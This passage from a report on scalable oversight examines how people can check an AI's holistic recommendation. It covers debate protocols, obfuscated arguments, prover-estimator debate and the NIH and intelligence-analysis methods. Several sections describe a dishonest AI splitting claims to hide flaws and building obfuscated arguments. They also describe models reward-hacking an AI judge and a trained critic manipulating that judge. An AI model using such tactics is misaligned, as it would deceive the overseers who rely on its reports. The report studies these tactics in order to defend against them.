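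Showing that a list is incomplete is much easier. Someone who learns that nobody has built A's instrument can add this as a sixth piece, and a checker can confirm it without knowing anything else about the case. The organiser then has to decide whether it could change the choice. If A leads B by 30 points on the first five pieces, and the missing instrument could not reasonably lower its score by more than 10, A stays ahead. If A leads by only 5, someone has to decide how serious the problem is compared with everything in A's favour, which is a holistic judgment. Someone also had to look for the instrument, and the person most likely to do so is one who is trying to picture the whole project.

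An overall verdict can also warn the organiser that something is missing, even if nobody trusts it enough to decide by it alone. For the medical answers, the disagreement between the rubric and the judges who worked without it revealed faults that the rubric barely penalised. An organiser could ask a few people for their general view of a recommendation before they see the list of pieces, then investigate wherever that view differs from the total. Nobody can do this reliably for A and B if the material is too long for anyone to read. If an AI system reads it all instead, people again have to trust a judgment they cannot assess.

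The funder could still test this kind of splitting on smaller decisions. Suppose the same AI system recommends 50 small grants, each simple enough for one person to study in full, and the same organiser splits each recommendation into pieces. If the people who study the whole cases find no decisive omission in any of the 50, the true rate of such omissions for decisions of that kind is probably below 6%, since a higher rate would give zero omissions in 50 cases less than 5% of the time. That figure may not hold for A and B, because large, unfamiliar projects offer more chances to miss a decisive fact.

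## When the split is chosen by someone who wants to mislead

So far, whoever split the recommendation wanted an accurate verdict. But if nobody can read all the material on A and B, the AI system that recommends A may also have to propose how people should check that recommendation. Models already learn to exploit rubrics that people wrote. A system that chooses the pieces itself can split the recommendation in whatever way makes checkers least likely to find its weakest point.

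### Recursive debate

One remedy is to give the system an opponent. In recursive debate, one AI system makes a claim and splits it into pieces that together imply it. A second system disputes one piece as false. The first system then splits that piece, and the process repeats until the disputed piece is simple enough for a person to judge. The first system wins if the person accepts that piece and loses if the person rejects it.

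*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI programmer that submits a large software change. An AI reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can now settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without having read the program.

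In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle any question in PSPACE, but their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In their debate about counting primes, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains the mistake, and may need to recount both halves to find out. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this assumption causes serious trouble in practice. They had never expected real debaters to have unlimited power, but had hoped that a trained system would understand hard problems in some compact way and could unpack only the parts that a judge needed to see.

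### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. The researchers found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as making only true statements that together gave a false impression. To counter that tactic, they added to every round the claim that the answers so far favoured the debater's side, which the opponent could challenge like any other claim.

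Researchers studying debate found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can find it. Such arguments are fairly simple to make. The dishonest debater chooses a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of these statements in the same way.

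A version in pure logic shows why this works. Suppose *F* is a false answer and *P* is an unrelated statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims "*P*" and "if *P*, then *F*". If *P* is false, the first claim is false. If *P* is true, the second is false, because it leads from something true to something false. So exactly one claim is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether *P* is true. Splitting both claims again with new statements gives four pieces, then eight, and still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

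The honest opponent can only reply that any given piece has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, each had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

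The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments are good evidence that the tactic works in ordinary language, but they don't show how often an expert new to the argument would miss the flaw.

### A composite number that is hard to factor

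Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. If *N* is an odd prime, then 2^(*N* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. For 91, the remainder is 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without revealing its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this test, but a refined version, the Miller–Rabin test, can make errors as rare as the user likes.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime. If 91 were not prime, it would have a divisor from 2 to 9, because two factors larger than its square root would multiply to more than 91. The debater therefore claims that 91 has no divisor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The opponent tries a few numbers, finds that 7 divides 91, and challenges the second claim.

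The same argument is much harder to refute for RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly confirm that it is composite, so they know that one of the intervals contains a divisor. But the dishonest debater's split replaces this easy question with the hard one of which interval that is. An opponent who could pick the right interval every time, until only one number was left, would have factored RSA-2048, and nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers of this size. If the debaters halve the interval each time, they need about 1,024 rounds, and an opponent who guesses will reach the divisor about once in 2^1,024 debates.

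Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the primality test is far easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in that proof is much stronger evidence than failing to find a divisor. In the physics debates, nobody had such a clear explanation. An expert might feel that an argument took a needlessly messy approach, but this feeling came from having solved many problems and was hard to justify to a judge.

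The same could happen with A and B. Suppose the system claims that A's team will get its result first, and splits this into 200 claims, each that a particular rival laboratory will not beat A's team. If every rival independently has a 1% chance of beating A's team, each claim is 99% likely to be true, but there is an 87% chance that at least one is false. A specialist might know that teams like A's usually lose such races but be unable to name the winner, so whichever claim the specialist challenges will probably be true.

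Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if an opponent could find its flaws by searching at random. The argument must therefore be small, or robust enough to fail only if many of its pieces are wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. The debaters could instead write out everything in steps a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

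### Making the prover find the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first proposed in 2025, changes who has to locate the error. The prover still splits the claim, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each piece is to be true. The July 2026 version works as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no to the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
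2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the current claim into pieces.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false pieces.
4. A computer draws one combination at random from these probabilities and applies a combination rule that both sides agreed on beforehand. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
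5. The prover picks one piece, and the process repeats from step 2 with that piece as the current claim.
6. When only a simple piece is left, a person judges it, and this verdict replaces the computer's draw.

If *p* is the estimator's probability and *v* is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the prover scores *v* − *p* after saying "too low", *p* − *v* after saying "too high", and 0 after saying "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round. The prover also gets a small bonus at the start if its answer matches a random yes or no drawn using the estimator's first probability.

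Suppose a dishonest prover claims that a large composite number is prime and splits the possible divisors into 100 intervals, one of which contains a divisor. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. The test doesn't locate the divisor, so the estimator gives each of the 100 pieces a 99% probability of being true, and a probability of 1 that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent, and the prover gains nothing in step 4.

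The prover must now pick an interval. If it doesn't know where the divisor is either, it can pick one at random and say that 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 points 99% of the time and loses 0.99 points 1% of the time, which averages to zero. To score well, it must pick the interval containing the divisor and say that 99% is too high, which would require factoring the number. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because the estimator loses nothing by not knowing where the flaw is.

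### Stability

A dishonest estimator can also use the same defence against an honest prover. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 pieces, all true and all necessary. The estimator can again say that exactly one is false and that each is 99% likely to be true. The honest prover picks any piece and says that 99% is too low, and a person confirms that the piece is true. The prover gains only 0.01 points, hardly more than the dishonest prover's average of zero. With two such levels of splitting, the estimator's error on the final piece can be as small as 0.0001.

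Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the pieces cannot greatly change the verdict on the whole. Let *z* be the correct answers to the pieces and *M* the combination rule. Now replace *z* with random answers *z*′, each of which is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The errors can be linked in any way. The split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε* and every such *z*′,

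P(*M*(*z*′) ≠ *M*(*z*)) ≤ *ρε*

For example, suppose we judge that a drug works if most studies favour it, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority requires overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone overturns a random quarter of the favourable studies, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4, and the verdict always changes. So *ρ* is 4. For the claim with 100 necessary pieces, *ρ* is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each piece can be enough to make the whole claim false.

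An earlier preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Its definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, the chances that a piece is true given the answers to other pieces. The corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities, the chances that each piece is true on its own. The difference matters for the dishonest estimator above, where each piece on its own has only a 1% chance of being false but must be false if the other 99 are true. Limiting changes in conditional probabilities would rule out this strategy by assumption, even though an estimator can use it.

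### Which true arguments fail

The corrected theorem has two parts. Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot expect to do well. Whatever strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average score below

(share of the prover's answers that are right) / *ρ*^(*d* + 1) + *η*

where *d* is the number of levels of splitting, and *η* can be as small as the developer likes if the estimator uses more computation. This holds even if the prover's split is unstable and nobody can answer the pieces.

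The other part, usually called completeness, is that an honest prover can succeed. This report calls it protocol completeness to avoid confusion with a split that leaves nothing out. An honest prover scores at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) on average against any estimator, but only if it can answer every piece and its split is *ρ*-stable. With *ρ* = 4 and one level of splitting, that minimum is 1/16, or about 0.06 points. The honest prover with 100 necessary pieces scored only 0.01.

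The protocol would therefore reject some correct recommendations. Suppose 41 considerations of equal weight bear on the choice, and A wins by 21 to 20. Reversing any one of the 21 would make B the winner, so *ρ* is 21. Rejecting A may matter little to the funder here, because programmes this closely matched are probably about equally good. It matters more when A is clearly the better choice but will work only if each of 20 separate components works. The protocol has no difficulty when everything depends on a single fact, such as whether A's instrument exists. In that case *ρ* is only 1, because an error about the instrument changes the verdict no more often than the error occurs.

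A system could also know that A is better without being able to answer the pieces, just as a specialist can recognise a bad project without being able to say why. Its recommendation would then fail no matter how stable the argument was. Both mistakes are on the safe side, because the funder loses some good recommendations but doesn't approve bad ones. The prover also needs only one stable split, and training should encourage it to look for one.

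Soundness has its own limits. The estimator's computation grows by a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* pieces, which is about 33,000 for five pieces and about a billion for ten, so each split must have few pieces. The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, not any particular question such as the one about A and B. The proof uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, so nobody could use that method on a question that is still open. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to find it.

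### Objecting to a fragile split

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed two of these limits. In its protocol, the first debater splits a claim into pieces and states an answer for each one. The second debater may object that the verdict is too sensitive to small errors, and if a calculation confirms this, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise, the second debater picks a piece at random, with probabilities that depend on how the pieces combine, and the debate continues on that piece.

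The second debater never has to work out which pieces are false. If the main claim is false, a single debate with *d* levels exposes it with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. The table gives this probability for three levels, assuming every claim has the same structure.

| Support for each claim | *ρ* | Chance that one debate exposes a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive fact | 1 | Certain |
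| 90 of 99 papers, majority needed | 2.2 | 1 in 11 |
| 66 of 99 papers, majority needed | 3.9 | 1 in 59 |
| 20 steps, all needed | 20 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 50 of 99 papers, majority needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

A tree with three levels and 99 papers at each split ends in 970,299 pieces. But if 66 of the 99 papers support each claim, about 175 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time. If only 50 support each claim, a single wrong paper could reverse the verdict, and the second debater would have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues say people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong.

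Their guarantee holds for every individual question, and each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same tree if its only access to human judgment is through questions, because any such protocol would need on the order of *ρ*^*d* human verdicts. The difficulty with fragile arguments is therefore not specific to either protocol.

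A more basic difficulty for holistic judgments is that both protocols assume everyone accepts a simple rule for combining the pieces before the debate begins. In Li and colleagues' example, which sounds similar to the funder's problem, an AI agent writes a paper in quantitative social science, and a claim counts as true if most correct, published papers support it. Two competent funders who disagree about A and B often disagree about this kind of rule. The theorems show how to catch a system that lies about the pieces, provided people have already agreed how much each piece matters.

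### Debates in front of weak judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler form of debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In one of the two conditions, a critic as strong as the first model also gave its view. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require a model to work out the rule behind coloured grids. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions.

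| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in F1, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions, and a single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges mostly summarised its objections without testing them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, instead emphasises that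 the judge must have a minimum level of ability. Five pairs are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

This is encouraging for the use of critics, but it provides little evidence about splitting, because the judge could see the whole problem and solution, and nobody divided the solution into pieces.

Training is a harder test, because it gives both sides time to learn how to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how Google DeepMind trained models on competition mathematics with another model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When a second model criticised every solution, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached a higher peak accuracy than training on the judge's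 verdicts alone, and adding the critic closed about 45% of that gap.

But the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its critiques because accuracy collapsed in early trials without a limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may argue dishonestly, because the developers discard it after training, but they count its manipulation of the judge among the main drawbacks of their method. They also worry that a length limit could keep the critic from explaining a subtle flaw, which might be the only flaw that matters to a funder.

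Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the one attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate itself, using questions about long passages of text and a larger model in place of the human judge. They report that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful, and they blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. This is weak evidence against the protocol because the models had only about a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also worked from the 2025 preprint, which had the faulty definition of stability.

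### When the person checking makes mistakes

The theorems about debate treat the human verdict on the last piece as correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this assumption in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which considers a single AI system with no opponent. Their main example is a conference schedule that the system claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. The organiser then repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it, and rejects the schedule if any check fails.

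If there are *J* requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability *c*, a schedule with a conflict passes one random check with probability at most 1 − *c*/*J*. With 100 requirements, an organiser who makes no mistakes needs 299 checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. An organiser who makes a mistake in 1% of checks needs 302. But that organiser has only about a 5% chance of completing all 302 checks without a mistake, so if every mistake leads to a rejection, they will reject nearly all good schedules. To accept 90% of good schedules, the organiser could make a mistake in only about one check in 2,900.

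Small checks work much better when each is more likely to expose a false claim. To test whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a person can multiply *A* by *B* in full, or choose a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. A wrong product fails the random-vector test at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compared one full multiplication with five random-vector tests, giving the person the same total effort for both methods. On their assumptions, a person would accept a wrong product at most 6.2% of the time with the full multiplication and at most 3.3% with the five tests. However, the guaranteed rate of accepting a correct product also falls, from 93.8% to 91.1%.

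These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, not on measurements of people. The full multiplication also met Zhang and colleagues' targets when they assumed it was half as demanding. Splitting therefore helps only if it makes each check easy enough to offset the extra chances for error.

Schedules and matrix products resemble the funder's decision even less than programming problems and puzzles do. None of the 2026 experiments used research or strategic judgments, and Elasky and colleagues say it is only a hypothesis that their results extend to fuzzier tasks. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude claims without a definite truth value, which may include claims about how much A would serve the funder's aims.

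Their schedule example does suggest a useful safeguard. The organiser writes the list of requirements before the system produces any output, so the system cannot choose what people check. The organiser can still follow up anything suspicious, as long as some checks are still drawn at random from the original list. A funder could likewise have someone list all the figures quoted in the recommendation and check a random sample. But nobody can list all the considerations that decide between A and B without reading material that only the system has read.

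## Research priorities, strategic assessments and design trade-offs taken apart

Charities, intelligence agencies and engineering firms divided holistic judgments into pieces long before anyone hoped to train AI systems this way. Their methods show which pieces people can check separately and what they still have to judge as a whole.

### A formula with one disputed factor

Many funders who want to do as much good as possible compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this framework around 2013, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later turned it into a formula. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises the formula, gives its three factors under slightly different names:

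- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying them gives

(good / % solved) × (% solved / % increase) × (% increase / dollar) = good / dollar

The two percentages each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving the good that an extra dollar would do, which is what the funder wants to know.

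Suppose A's field spends $100 million a year and B's spends $20 million. An extra $1 million is then a 1% increase for A's field and a 5% increase for B's. The other figures in the table are also invented, and "good" is in arbitrary units.

| Factor | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: good per 1% of the problem solved | 300 | 100 |
| Tractability: % solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 to 1 | 0.3 |
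| Neglectedness: % more resources per extra $1 million | 1 | 5 |
| Good per extra $1 million | 30 to 300 | 150 |

Specialists disagree only about A's tractability. Optimists think A's instrument will work and put it at 1, while pessimists put it at 0.1. A is the better choice if the true figure is above 0.5, so the funder could have every other number in the table checked and still not know which programme to support.

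Once someone has decided which groups belong to each field, a checker can look up what the field spends without reading either proposal. Importance depends partly on values. Tractability is often the hardest factor to judge. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, people who agree on a cause often disagree about tractability when they choose a strategy, and these disputes can become vicious.

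The units also cancel only if every checker means the same thing by "the problem". Suppose A aims to cure a disease. One checker rates the importance of curing all its forms, and another estimates how much of a single form extra money would cure. If that form accounts for a tenth of the disease, the product is ten times too high, although both checkers answered sensibly. A system trained to win approval for A could learn to define the problem broadly for the first checker and narrowly for the second.

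The formula works best when small increases in resources bring small amounts of progress. If field A can do nothing without a $30 million instrument, the first $1 million achieves nothing on its own, and the last $1 million is worth a great deal. The next donation would then be better spent on a field that has already raised $29 million than on one that has raised nothing, even though the first field is less neglected. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight in general.

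### One chain of reasoning or several perspectives

If the funder gives the optimists and pessimists equal weight, A's expected value is 165 and B's is 150, so the formula favours A. Karnofsky would call this sequence thinking. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he describes it as breaking a decision into key questions, making a best guess at each, and accepting whatever the guesses imply. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes what each one favours, and gives more weight to those that seem more reliable.

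His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for uncertainty. They cut the vaccination estimate by 50% twice, which leaves a quarter of it, and the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which it easily could be if the calculation includes enough future lives.

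A cluster thinker would count the same calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity and weigh it against several firmer points in favour of vaccination, such as expert opinion and the record of similar charities. Karnofsky says an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another should get no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. For A and B, the result of 165 to 150 would be one weak point for A. If most specialists preferred B, and B's team had done better on earlier projects, the funder would choose B.

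Karnofsky mainly argues that one missing or badly estimated number can ruin a sequence. He cites a case for cryonics with ten conditions, each of which its author considered 50% to 80% likely. If one condition rated at 50% should have been rated at 1 in 100,000, the final probability is 50,000 times too high. He also argues that successful forecasting systems combine several models and limit the influence of any one. If one part of such a system differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion, the operators would suspect a programming error.

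Karnofsky acknowledges that this caution can give "this charity seems better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important", even though the second claim might be true. He thinks sequence thinking is better for discussion and for finding surprising ideas, and cluster thinking is better for deciding what to do. The two give the same answer when the calculation is reliable enough.

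Sequences are easier to hand out to separate checkers, because each step is explicit. But a checker who approves one step cannot notice that another is missing. Perspectives can be checked separately too, since one person can survey specialists while another looks up how earlier projects turned out. Someone must still judge how much to trust each perspective, which Karnofsky explains roughly as the chance that a view would survive more information and better thinking. He admits that cluster thinking is hard to describe or formalise, and says he sometimes gives an argument little weight even when he finds no flaw in it. A funder who responds to a system this way may be right, but the response gives the system little information about what to improve.

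### Grant scores and a separate verdict

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, asks reviewers to score proposals both on separate criteria and overall. In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) studied how the two kinds of score are related in 123,707 applications for NIH's main research grant from 2010 to 2013. Reviewers scored five criteria from 1 (best) to 9. If the panel discussed an application, the panel members also rated its likely overall impact, and NIH multiplied their average rating by ten to get a score from 10 (best) to 90.

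The table shows how much the overall score improved when one criterion improved by a point and the others stayed the same.

| Criterion | Subject | Improvement in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Methods and plan | 7.6 |
| Significance | Importance of the question | 3.4 |
| Innovation | New ideas or techniques | 1.4 |
| Investigators | The team | 1.0 |
| Environment | The institution | −0.2 |

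Together, the five scores explained 74.8% of the variation in overall scores among the 71,651 applications that panels discussed. Adding the applicant's career stage, institution and many other characteristics raised this only to 75.7%. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* found a similar pattern for career awards. The score for the research plan correlated most strongly with overall impact, at 0.78, and the score for the institution correlated least, at 0.49.

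The unexplained quarter of the variance is large enough to matter, because overall scores had a standard deviation of 13.2 points and a prediction from the parts would typically miss by about 6.6 points. The parts also interacted slightly. An application one point better than average on both approach and significance gained about 11.8 points overall, compared with 11.0 from adding the two separate effects.

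The five scores correctly predicted the funding outcome for 89.3% of applications, but predicting that NIH would fund none of them would have been correct for about 81%.

These figures are weak evidence about independent checks. Each reviewer read the whole application and scored all five criteria, and the scores correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.75. Some reviewers may have formed an overall opinion first and chosen scores to match. The final score also came from the whole panel after a discussion, so some of the unexplained variation may reflect what members learned there, and some may be noise. Most importantly, Eblen and colleagues compared the criterion scores with the panel's verdict and not with the results of the research, so even a perfect prediction of the overall score would not show that the panel had chosen well.

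NIH changed its criteria for applications due from 25 January 2025. NIH (2023) explained that reviewers had complained about the complexity of the process, and that there was concern about applicants' reputations influencing the scores. The new framework groups the old criteria into three factors:

- Factor 1 is the importance of the research, including innovation, scored from 1 to 9.
- Factor 2 is rigour and feasibility, also scored from 1 to 9.
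- Factor 3 is expertise and resources, which reviewers mark as appropriate or as having gaps.

Reviewers still give a separate overall score, and an NIH guide (2025) tells them not to average the first two factors to get it. The score for importance limits how good the overall score can be, because excellent methods cannot make an unimportant project important. Weaknesses in the other factors can then worsen the overall score, and reviewers must judge by how much.

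Suppose one project scores 2 for importance and 6 for rigour, and another scores 6 for importance and 2 for rigour. Both average 4. Under the guide, the second project can score no better than 6 overall, while the first could score anywhere from 2 to 9, depending on how badly its weak methods damage the results. The guide gives no formula for judging that damage, and a flaw that makes one experiment less precise may well affect the score differently from a flaw that makes all of them meaningless. NIH tells reviewers that a project doesn't need to be strong in every category to have a major impact.

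The separate overall score is older than the new framework, and NIH described the earlier version in much the same way, as reflecting the different weights a reviewer gave the criteria. Reviewers still choose the weights. In its *Reviewer Guide* for panel meetings, NIH asks them to explain where their weighting differs from their colleagues' and describes the goal of the discussion as "clarity, not consensus".

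The factors are not fully separate. Reviewers may object under Factor 2 that a disease is too rare for a study to recruit enough patients, but they must raise any doubts about the team's recruiting experience under Factor 3, so that they don't count the same weakness twice. However, whether 200 patients is a realistic target can depend on who is recruiting them, so someone has to consider both factors together.

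After the panel judges an application, NIH officials make another holistic judgment when they decide what to fund. Under the funding strategy announced in November 2025, they weigh peer review against health priorities, the research workforce and the available money (NIH, 2025). NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes to stop telling these officials the final overall score. They would still see the factor scores and written critiques, but in place of the overall score they would see only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or "not discussed". NIH's reasons include that the scores are estimates and don't distinguish perfectly between applications. Discussed applications still received an overall score under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), issued in September.

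NIH's practice shows that an experienced funder finds separate scores useful but doesn't trust a formula to combine them. It is weaker evidence that this approach is right. Dawes found that simple formulas usually did at least as well as people who combined the same information in their heads. Researchers would need to know how the projects NIH rejected would have turned out to find out whether that holds for NIH's decisions.

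### Competing hypotheses in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts often have to decide which of several explanations fits scattered and unreliable evidence. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop them from favouring the explanation they thought of first. It works roughly as follows:

1. The analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses and the relevant evidence.
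2. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then marks how consistent or inconsistent each item is with each hypothesis.
3. Items that fit every hypothesis equally well cannot help to choose between them, so the analyst removes them or gives them less attention.
4. The analyst adds up the inconsistencies for each hypothesis and ignores the supporting evidence. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is the most likely, and the analyst rejects those with the most.
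5. The analyst checks how the conclusion would change if important items were wrong, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

The elimination in step 4 relies on the idea that supporting evidence often fits several hypotheses, while a real contradiction can rule one out.

Suppose a country has moved troops to its neighbour's border. It may be planning an invasion, holding an exercise, or bluffing to get its way in talks that began last month. In this matrix, 0 means consistent, 1 inconsistent and 2 strongly inconsistent.

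| Evidence | Invasion | Exercise | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops are at the border | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The army has sent blood supplies there | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The government announced an exercise a year ago | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Most reservists are still at home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Invasion has the lowest total. Separate checks can be very useful here. One person can confirm from photographs that the blood supplies moved, and an army doctor can say whether exercises normally involve moving them. Neither needs to know about the talks. If the doctor says that large exercises routinely do, the 2 for exercise becomes 0, and exercise becomes the leading hypothesis.

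But someone still has to think of the right hypotheses. If the troops are really there to put down a revolt at home and nobody listed that possibility, every mark in the matrix can be correct and the conclusion will still be wrong. Someone also has to notice when several items come from one informant or, in a safety assessment, when ten studies share a hidden assumption. An AI system that filled in the matrix could leave out an inconvenient hypothesis or enter one report as three items.

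The elimination rule also discards information. Suppose each of five independent items would appear 90% of the time before an invasion and 60% of the time before an exercise. An analyst might reasonably mark all five as consistent with both, so none would count. Yet together they multiply the odds of an invasion by 1.5^5, or about 7.6. The matrix also omits base rates. If exercises are 20 times as common as invasions, an exercise is still about 2.6 times as likely even after all five items appear.

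### Controlled tests of the matrix

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly chose half the analysts to receive a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The others had no such training and could work as they liked.

All the analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts also had 12 items of evidence, such as the man's language, and knew how common each was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem gave the correct answer, assuming the items were independent. The man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the largest tribe, the Dengo.

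| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well items distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
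| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some totals are smaller because Dhami and colleagues could not assess every untrained analyst on every measure.

The training made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. Trained analysts were right 36% of the time, compared with 33% for untrained analysts and 25% for random guessing. Only five trained analysts followed the elimination rule, which counts only the inconsistent evidence. Most added up the evidence on both sides, as the untrained analysts did. Dhami and colleagues consider this a better strategy because it uses more of the information.

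Consistent scoring seemed to matter. Of the five analysts who scored the evidence consistently, four chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the other 29. ACH gives little guidance on what makes an item inconsistent or strongly inconsistent, so a trained analyst could easily mark similar items differently. A clearer scoring rule might therefore help, although five people are too few to show this.

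The experiment was also too small to rule out a real effect of the training. The true effect on accuracy could be anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points to a gain of 29. The analysts received the hypotheses ready-made, so the experiment did not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do worse on real problems, where the evidence is vague and sometimes deliberately misleading. That seems plausible for the scoring, but less so for the search for hypotheses.

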